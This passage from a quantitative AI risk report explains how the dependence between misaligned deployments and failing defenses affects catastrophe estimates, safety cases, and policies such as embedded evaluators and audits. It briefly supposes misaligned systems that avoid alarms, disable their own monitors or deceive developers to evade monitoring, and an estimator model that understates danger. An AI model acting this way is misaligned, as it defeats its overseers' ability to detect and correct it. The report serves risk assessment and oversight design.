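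He also thought that independence mattered less than whether the model had left out something important, such as that attackers might put in far more effort once attacks become profitable, defenders might spend more as their losses grow, or governments might step in if the damage becomes extreme. An analyst should look for missing causes before refining a correlation, but several of his examples are themselves forms of dependence. The first makes the number of attacks rise with their success, and the second makes defenses improve as attacks increase. Listing what a model leaves out can therefore also help an analyst find shared causes.

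When an expert estimates the total directly, the answer includes whatever correlation the expert had in mind, but nobody else can inspect that correlation. Asking for both the steps and the total takes only one more question. SaferAI's researchers say they would like to do this and use the direct answers to find where their models are unrealistic.

### Bounds that need no new estimate

The cheapest method is to calculate how much the dependence could possibly matter. Two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens at all. If their probabilities are P(A) and P(B), then

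P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1, or 0 if that is negative

With averages of 4.8% and 16%, the risk of catastrophe is between 0 and 4.8%, whatever the dependence. If a regulator would accept a 5% risk, the analyst can stop here. If the limit is 1%, the bounds are too wide to determine whether the risk is acceptable. The product of the averages, 0.8%, is below that limit, but using it as the estimate assumes that the two probabilities are uncorrelated.

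Adding defenses doesn't lower the upper bound unless one of them fails less often than a misaligned deployment occurs. In the earlier example with separate averages for detection, response and containment, multiplying the probability of misaligned deployment by the three failure probabilities gave 0.49%, but the upper bound was 4.8%. The system therefore looked about ten times safer under the assumption of independence than at the upper bound.

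An analyst who knows a little more can narrow the range. If she is sure that the dependence isn't negative, the lower bound rises from zero to the product of averages. She can also set limits on how often the defenses fail. Suppose she is confident that the failure rate is at least 5% at the best-run company and at most 60% at the worst. The risk is then between 0.048 × 0.05 and 0.048 × 0.60, or 0.2% to 2.9%. The upper figure uses a stressed failure rate, like the downturn loss rate that bank regulators require.

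Some nuclear analysts set a minimum probability for a string of human errors, because they doubt that any crew is as reliable as multiplying the individual error probabilities would suggest. An AI risk analyst could do the same by not using a conditional ratio below, say, 5% without specific evidence. The minimum would be arbitrary, but it would stop a long list of imperfect defenses from producing a tiny risk estimate.

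### Five levels of dependence

Nuclear engineers also have to estimate how often an operator who has made one mistake will make another. The usual tool is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann. If k is the chance of the second error when the two are independent, THERP gives five possible values for its chance after the first error:

| Dependence | Formula | If k is 16% | If k is 1% | Risk, with k at 16% and deployment at 4.8% |
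|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 16% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 20% | 6% | 1.0% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 28% | 15% | 1.3% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 58% | 50.5% | 2.8% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% | 4.8% |

All five are versions of one formula, a + (1 − a)k, where a is the degree of dependence and equals 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. The first failure makes the second certain with probability a, and otherwise leaves its chance at k. Moderate dependence gives the same 28% as a latent correlation of 0.2. The careful and racing developers, with a ratio of 51%, have a degree of dependence of about 41%, a little below "high".

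As with the beta factor, dependence matters most when failures are rare. When k is 1%, even low dependence makes failure six times as likely. High dependence gives almost the same result whether k is 1% or 16%, so an analyst who expects high dependence gains little from measuring more precisely how well defenses work on average.

The percentages themselves have almost no evidence behind them. According to Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them when data became available, yet engineers have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park propose estimating a from experiments. If w people make the first error and m of them also make the second, then

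a = (m/w − k) / (1 − k)

with negative results counted as zero. They applied this to students starting up a simulated nuclear plant. Their eight published examples range from 20% to 100%, but each rests on only 12 to 16 trials and one or two double failures. One of the 100% figures comes from a single student who got both actions wrong. They also had to borrow k, at 0.1%, from another method. In the pair with the lowest estimate, one of the five students who failed the first action also failed the second. Raising k to 10% would cut that estimate from 20% to 11%.

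### From control rooms to companies

THERP's levels are more useful for AI if the analyst has a reason for choosing one. SPAR-H, a simpler method that borrows them, considers whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions are close in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether new cues appear in between. Each criterion has a rough equivalent at an AI developer:

| In a control room | At an AI developer |
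|---|---|
| Same crew? | Do the same managers approve releases and shutdowns? |
| Close in time? | Has anything changed since the release, such as the leadership or the budget for safety? |
| Same place? | Do the release tests and the monitors run on systems that the AI can alter? |
| No new cues? | Do the monitors look only for the warning signs that the release tests already missed? |

These criteria matter because people tend to keep acting on their understanding of a situation until something changes it. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, therefore tell analysts to ask why the first error happened. An operator who has misdiagnosed the problem is probably more likely to make the next error, but one who understands the situation and presses the wrong button is not. Similarly, managers who release a misaligned system because they are convinced it is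 safe will probably explain away the first alerts too. If a tester runs an old version of a test by accident, we can infer little about the company's monitoring.

Whaley and Kelly give an example from a reactor shut down for maintenance, where a relief valve stuck open and about 2,000 gallons of coolant drained away. The operators isolated the leak within 17 minutes. In the analysts' worst sequence, the operators miss the leak and then fail to inject water in the 70 minutes they have left. Whaley and Kelly assign zero dependence between these two failures, because the falling water level would make the pumps malfunction and set off alarms, and the operators would have to reconsider.

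That reasoning transfers poorly to a misaligned AI system. Unlike draining coolant, a system that understands monitoring may deliberately avoid setting off alarms. Alarms also help only if people believe them. Whaley and Kelly say that information has no effect on dependence if operators rationalize it away, as the operators at Bhopal did when they decided their pressure gauge was faulty.

There is still a serious argument for starting from zero dependence. THERP treats dependence as normal between small steps, such as pressing buttons and turning switches. Whaley and Kelly hold that larger events, each made up of many tasks, are normally independent, and that an analyst should have a compelling reason before assuming otherwise. Releasing an AI system and failing to contain it months later are large events, often involving different people. But Whaley and Kelly also say that organizational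 culture can create dependence between different crews and over long periods. An analyst would have a compelling reason to assume dependence at a company where the same executives can overrule both testers and security staff.

They also warn against double counting. An analyst who has already raised her estimate of defense failure because the company is in a hurry shouldn't choose a higher level of dependence for the same reason.

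In 2021 the NRC published a newer model in which the analyst assesses how the first failure changes the context of later actions. This fits cases where a misaligned deployment itself damages the defenses. Like the beta factor, THERP's levels can't represent negative dependence, so an analyst who expects it needs separate cases or a copula.

I would use THERP's levels as a common vocabulary and not as measurements. If two reviewers choose "low" and "high" for the same company, they can compare their answers to the four questions above, which is easier than arguing about whether a correlation is 0.1 or 0.5.

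### Asking experts about the right world

The most demanding method is to ask experts for the conditional ratio itself. An obvious question would be:

> How likely is it that an AI developer's defenses would fail to stop a misaligned system?

This is a bad question because it invites the expert to imagine an average company. A better one makes her think about how the deployment happened first:

> Suppose a leading AI developer deploys a misaligned system next year. What are two or three ways this could have happened, including what rivals were doing, how long testing lasted and who approved the release? How likely is each, given that the deployment happened? In each case, how likely is it that detection, response and containment fail to prevent a catastrophe, defined as at least a million deaths?

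The wording shouldn't describe the developer as reckless, because some careful companies will also deploy misaligned systems. It also shouldn't include the claim that nobody has noticed the problem, because the expert would then assume that detection had already failed. Asking for several explanations keeps her from basing her whole estimate on the most dramatic one.

For example, an expert might think that 50% of misaligned deployments would come from rushed releases, 30% from alignment being harder than expected, and 20% from bad luck at careful companies. If she expects the defenses to fail 60%, 40% and 10% of the time in these three situations, her estimate of the chance that they fail given a misaligned deployment is 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.02, or 44%.

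SaferAI's procedure is a sensible way to collect expert estimates. Experts first make estimates alone, then discuss them as a group and revise them. During the discussion, people with strong forecasting records question the experts' reasoning. For each number, the experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. These steps can reduce overconfidence.

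To test whether a reviewer was paying attention, Murray and colleagues also secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. One expert is a small sample, but an analyst could test in the same way whether reviewers notice neglected dependence, by giving them a conditional ratio estimated for an average company.

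AI systems can produce estimates much more cheaply than people can. In SaferAI's tests, the AI estimates closely followed the trend and reasoning of one of two groups of human experts. Jackson and colleagues worry about circularity, because the estimating system shares its architecture with the systems it assesses. The problem is worse for misaligned AI than for cyberattacks, since an estimator with the same hidden fault as the deployed system might also understate the danger.

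### Checking that the answers fit together

Experts can give answers that are individually reasonable but can't all be true. The average chance that the defenses would fail has to equal the weighted average of their chances with and without a misaligned deployment:

P(fail) = P(deployed) × P(fail | deployed) + P(not deployed) × P(fail | not deployed)

Here "fail" means that the defenses would not stop a misaligned system if one were deployed. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a misaligned deployment at 30%, the average chance of failure at 16%, and the chance of failure after a misaligned deployment at 60%. The chance of a misaligned deployment and failure together is then 30% × 60% = 18%. This can't be higher than the average chance of failure, so at least one of the expert's answers must be wrong.

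A more revealing check is to ask about the same link in the opposite direction. Suppose the expert says 4.8% for a misaligned deployment, 16% for an average failure of the defenses, and 51% for failure after a misaligned deployment. Some days later, the analyst asks how likely a developer is to deploy a misaligned system if an audit has just shown that its defenses wouldn't stop one. Since

P(deployed) × P(fail | deployed) = P(fail) × P(deployed | fail)

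the answer should be 0.048 × 0.51 / 0.16, or about 15%. If she says 5%, she has treated deployment as strong evidence of bad defenses, but bad defenses as almost no evidence of deployment. Her two sets of answers imply risks of 2.4% and 0.8%.

When answers conflict, the analyst should show the expert the conflict and let her choose what to change, because averaging the two risks would produce a number that nobody believes. Passing these checks doesn't make the answers accurate, since an expert who wrongly assumes independence throughout will pass them all.

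### Finding out whether the guess matters

Sensitivity testing means changing one input at a time to see how much the result changes. Jackson and colleagues note that an error in an input may matter less if a wide change to that input hardly affects the result. With the averages fixed at 4.8% and 16%, moving from zero to high dependence raises the risk from 0.8% to 2.8%. With dependence held at a moderate level, raising the chance of a misaligned deployment from 2% to 10% raises the risk from 0.6% to 2.8%. Dependence therefore matters about as much here as the chance of a misaligned deployment, which most analysts would spend far more time on.

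It is often more useful to work backwards from the decision. Suppose a company has to show that its risk is under 1%. With a 4.8% chance of misaligned deployment, the conditional ratio must be below 0.01 / 0.048, or 20.8%. If the defenses fail 16% of the time on average, the degree of dependence can be at most

(0.208 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) = 5.8%

That is barely above THERP's "low" level of dependence. Even without knowing the true dependence, a reviewer can see that the company's claim holds only if the failures are nearly independent, and can then ask for evidence that they are.

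Changing one input at a time can miss the effects of combinations, so the analyst should also try pessimistic values together. Both tests vary only the inputs in the model, so they can't reveal, for example, that the model leaves out a way for the AI system to disable its own monitors.

### Learning from near misses

A near miss is a misaligned deployment that somebody stopped or that did little harm. Each one shows how the defenses performed in the circumstances that matter. Suppose investigators find ten flawed systems that passed their release tests, and the company's monitors missed five of them. If the same monitors miss 16% of the problems in routine drills, Yang and Park's formula gives a degree of dependence of

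(0.50 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) = 40%

Even three cases can be informative. Imagine an analyst who considers zero, low, moderate and high dependence equally likely, and then learns that the monitors missed two of three flawed systems. Bayes' rule multiplies her starting probability for each level by the chance of that result:

| Dependence | Chance that a monitor misses a flawed system | Chance of missing exactly two of three | Probability before | Probability after |
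|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 16% | 6% | 25% | 9% |
| Low | 20% | 10% | 25% | 13% |
| Moderate | 28% | 17% | 25% | 22% |
| High | 58% | 42% | 25% | 56% |

Her average estimate of the miss rate rises from 31% to 43%. The calculation assumes that the three cases are independent. Three failures of the same monitor in the same week would be weaker evidence.

The bigger problem is that people hear about only some near misses. If a company learns of flawed systems mainly through its monitors, its records will omit the cases they missed, and the dependence between flawed deployments and weak defenses will look too low. If only embarrassing failures become public, the dependence will look too high. Jackson and colleagues say that near misses in AI are poorly documented. A useful record would include every known flawed deployment, how it was discovered, and whether each defense was working at the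 time. Even a good record would cover mostly small failures, and the dependence may be different in large ones.

### What a record without catastrophes can show

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is only weak evidence about the dependence between misaligned deployment and weak defenses. If one developer has a 4.8% chance of deploying a misaligned system in a given year, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 93% with zero dependence and 75% with high dependence. After ten such years, an analyst who began with even odds between the two should raise the probability of zero dependence only to 55%.

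This is because a quiet year usually doesn't test the defenses. If the chance of a misaligned deployment is 4.8% a year, there is a 61% chance that the developer never deploys a misaligned system in those ten years. Only the years with a misaligned deployment provide evidence about what happens afterwards, and the analyst may not know which years those were.

A harmless deployment of a weaker AI system also isn't evidence that the defenses work if the system couldn't have caused a catastrophe even without monitoring or containment. Such cases can still be useful if investigators record whether the monitors detected the misalignment and how quickly the staff responded.

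## Using the model to compare safety measures and review an estimate

An analyst who ignores the link between misaligned deployment and weak defenses will also misjudge which safety measures are worth paying for.

### Five measures compared

In the example of careful and racing developers, the risk of catastrophe was 0.0244. The table shows how much each of five measures would reduce it. For the first three, the estimate from averages multiplies the new chance of a misaligned deployment by the old conditional ratio of 0.51. For the last two, this estimate uses the change in the defenses' average failure rate.

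| Measure | Estimated cut in risk, from averages | True cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Halve misaligned deployments by careful developers | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| Halve misaligned deployments by racing developers | 42% | 49% |
| Reduce the share of racing developers from 20% to 10% | 40% | 49% |
| Halve defense failures at careful developers | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Halve defense failures at racing developers | 37.5% | 49% |

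Preventing one misaligned deployment prevents an average of 0.60 catastrophes at a racing developer and 0.05 at a careful one, a twelvefold difference. Cutting the defenses' failure rate by one percentage point reduces the risk of catastrophe five times as much in the racing case as in the careful case, even though the racing case has only a quarter of the weight.

The averages put these five measures in roughly the right order, but they can reverse the order in other comparisons. A funder might be choosing between the first measure in the table and a test that lowers misaligned deployments by racing developers from 20% to 19%. With a fixed ratio, the first appears to cut the risk by 8.3% and the second by 4.2%, but the actual cuts are 0.8% and 4.9%.

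One objection to targeting racing developers is that they are the least likely to adopt a new test. That lowers the chance of success, but even a program with a one in ten chance of halving misaligned deployments by racing developers has an expected benefit of 4.9%, six times the benefit of certain success with careful developers.

None of this holds if racing developers have the better defenses. In the earlier variation where defenses failed 19% of the time at careful developers and 4% at racing ones, halving misaligned deployments in either group would cut the risk by about a quarter. An analyst therefore needs some evidence about the direction of the dependence before using it to rank safety measures.

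### Defenses that still work under pressure

A defense reduces risk most if it still works when the company that deployed the system is under pressure. For example, a company's own response team might stop half of the catastrophes that the other defenses would miss when the company is careful, but only a tenth when it is racing. An outside team might stop a quarter in both cases. The company's team would look better in drills across the industry, stopping 42% on average. But it would cut the risk by only 11%, compared with 25% for the outside team, because most of the risk comes from companies that are racing.

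An analyst can judge whether a defense will keep working by asking who pays for it, who can switch it off, and who receives its reports. A monitoring team that shares a budget with the next model may lose staff when a competitor takes the lead. If the product manager can disable a monitor that slows the system down, it will probably be off during the busiest weeks. A team that reports only to the executive who approved the release has to tell that executive the approval was a mistake if it finds a serious problem.

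An outside defense can fail these tests too. A contractor who needs the company's business next year has a reason to be lenient, and a public agency may have too few staff to respond when several companies need help at once.

### Embedded evaluators

Three measures from 2026 bring outsiders into AI companies. The table gives their status as of November 2026.

| | Embedded evaluators | Illinois audit | White House accord |
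|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anthropic, and OpenAI has promised to follow | Large developers of frontier models | Six companies that signed |
| Legal force | None | State law with fines | None |
| Start | October 2026 at Anthropic | January 1, 2028 | Signed September 29, 2026 |
| Who chooses the outsider | The company | The company | The company |
| Main shared cause left in place | Race pressure | Race pressure | Race pressure and weak government oversight |

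Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the first measure in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), after OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face. Each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

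CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now have office space at Anthropic, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. As of mid-October, OpenAI had promised a similar arrangement but not yet provided it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

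These terms do fairly well on two of the three questions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR is also free to publish, so bad news doesn't have to pass through managers who may not want to hear it. But Anthropic chooses its evaluators, and those in its lowest tier of access still need its approval to publish. CNA adds that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

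The evaluators' role is to verify, report and assess, not to stop a release or shut a system down. This matters because, in the more realistic version of the earlier Bayesian network, detection and response must both work once containment has failed. The risk in that version was 2.9%. Evaluators who kept detection as good at companies with a weak safety culture as at those with a strong one would cut that risk by 11%. An outside body that kept response at its best everywhere would cut it by 17%. Doing both would cut it by 49%.

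Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that METR's six will spend most of their capacity just keeping up with the documents. If a company racing its competitors produces more documents and releases, a team of fixed size will miss a larger share of them when review matters most.

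The larger problem is that the developers who volunteer may be the ones who are already careful. If only careful developers invited evaluators in, and the evaluators prevented every catastrophe at those companies, the risk in the main example would fall by 1.6%. This probably understates the benefit of the real pledge, because careful companies can come under pressure later, when evaluators will already be inside. Still, it suggests that making the measure compulsory would reduce risk more than perfecting it at one company.

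In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now wants legislation that covers embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace of development. The last two would act on race pressure itself, like the third row of the table of measures. He also concedes that a company at the front of the field speeds up everyone else. The blogger thezvi criticizes Anthropic on this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and argues that its strategy of leading by example encourages rivals to race as well as to copy its safety practices. In this report's example, the strategy could improve the defenses at each kind of developer while increasing the share of developers that are racing.

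### The Illinois audit

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of leading AI developers. It applies to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but a company's audits begin one year after that date or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later.

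Each company must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from models it uses only internally. Every year an outside auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with these requirements and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The company publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

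Because the law is compulsory, it applies to large companies that would never volunteer. In the example, an audit that only lowered the defenses' failure rate at racing developers from 60% to 54% would cut the risk by 9.8%, about six times the largest cut possible from any measure limited to careful developers.

The state charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the act, so its work doesn't depend on any one company's goodwill. But the company being audited hires and pays the auditor. The act forbids payments that depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other, but the auditor may still want next year's contract. According to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, a draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee such auditors, so an auditor could lose its license as well as a client.

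Race pressure can still affect the standard the auditor applies. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company that fell behind could weaken its commitments and still pass. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company just over the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue, so the fine is unlikely to outweigh the value of releasing first.

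Other parts of the act may do more about weak safety culture. Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents can take concerns to the state, and the act bars companies from retaliating. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The state will publish information about incidents every year from 2029, but only in anonymous, aggregated form. Analysts will see how often incidents happen, but not whether the companies with poor testing also responded badly, which they need to know to estimate the dependence.

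### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits each company to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive all their reports and ensure the company fixes any problems.

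The board committee is the best part of this design because it gives auditors and safety staff a way to reach people other than the executives who approved a release. If directors also had a clear right to halt a system, the same executives could no longer block both the warning and the shutdown. But directors answer to shareholders, who may also want the company to beat its competitors.

The accord leaves most of the pressure in place. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will meet to develop standards themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord, like the companies' promises to pause, is easiest to abandon when companies are racing each other.

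It covers a broader group than the embedded evaluators do, since it includes xAI, which has some of the worst grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. However, the four companies that failed the index's section on risk assessment, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, haven't signed. More federal policy may follow. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says a new federal task force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on October 4, or by early February 2027.

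### Multiplying in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If a developer divides an overall risk target among several safeguards, it has to explain in its safety case why multiplying their failure probabilities gives the right overall risk.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a cap on existential risk, such as 1% per company per month, as judged by third-party assessors. A company subject to this rule would need something like a safety case to show that it complied.

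A company could try to meet the 1% target by allowing a 10% chance of a misaligned deployment and a 10% chance that the defenses fail. If the two failures are independent, the risk is exactly 1%. With "moderate" dependence on the THERP scale, the conditional ratio rises from 10% to 23% and the risk to 2.3%. Better average defenses alone wouldn't be enough, because the ratio can't fall below about 14% under moderate dependence. The company would have to cut the chance of a misaligned deployment to about 4%, make its defenses less dependent on the conditions that led to the deployment, or do some of both.

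The problem gets worse when a safety case multiplies the failure rates of more defenses. In Gan's scenario, which is based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements, the final model would have a hazard about 57 times the ceiling if nobody had done any safety research. Suppose a company promised to close that gap with three defenses that each fail 25% of the time. If they failed independently, they would reduce the hazard 64-fold, enough to bring it below the ceiling. But each defense could also average 25% by failing 70% of the time in the 10% of cases where the company neglects all three, and 20% of the time otherwise. The three would then reduce the hazard only 24-fold, leaving it at 2.4 times the ceiling.

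To justify the multiplication, the developer should word the second claim as a conditional: "If a misaligned system has passed our release tests, the chance that our defenses fail to stop it is below 10%." The evidence should come from similar conditions, such as near misses or surprise drills run in the last weeks before a release with the staff who would be on duty. The case should then list each shared cause as a possible reason the claim is wrong, and answer it. Without such evidence, the developer should use a stressed ratio or assume some dependence.

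Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that each simplification in a safety case has to be "true enough" for the decision at hand. In the 10% and 10% example, even "high" dependence gives a risk of 5.5%, so independence would be true enough if the limit were 6%, but not if it were 1%.

Race pressure can also weaken the safety case. Barrett and colleagues warn that pressure to move faster reduces scrutiny, and that AI-generated documents can look coherent when nobody understands the system they describe. They propose testing whether the decision-maker can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. For example, an assessor could ask an executive to predict how each number in the safety case would change if the release came a month earlier. Barrett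 and colleagues have worked through the approach for a fictional robotics company and for a book's argument about AI extinction risk, but they haven't yet tried the tests on real decision-makers.

A numerical target also needs a clear definition of a single failure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. A company might meet that goal for each component separately but still miss it if one budget cut could weaken its tests, monitors and response team together.

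### A reviewer's checklist

1. What question does each number answer? The second number in a two-step estimate should be conditional on a misaligned deployment, and not an industry average or the result of a drill in a quiet month.
2. Which shared causes did the analyst consider? She should have looked at race pressure, safety culture, outside oversight, the difficulty of alignment and the AI system's access to its own monitors. Each one she included should pass the two-path test. She should also have looked for at least one cause that pushes the other way.
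3. What range of dependence did she test? Zero, moderate and high dependence are a reasonable minimum, with a negative value if good defenses might encourage riskier releases. If the decision changes within that range, the report should say so prominently.
4. Are there signs of a hidden independence assumption? These are the most common:
   - The defenses have the same failure rate in every scenario.
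   - A simulation draws the chance of deployment and the chance of defense failure separately.
   - Several mediocre defenses multiply to a tiny risk.
   - The final range is much narrower than the ranges of the inputs.
   - A diagram has an arrow from a shared cause to the defenses, but the numbers hardly change along it.
   - A new safety measure gets the same credit at every company, including those that would switch it off.
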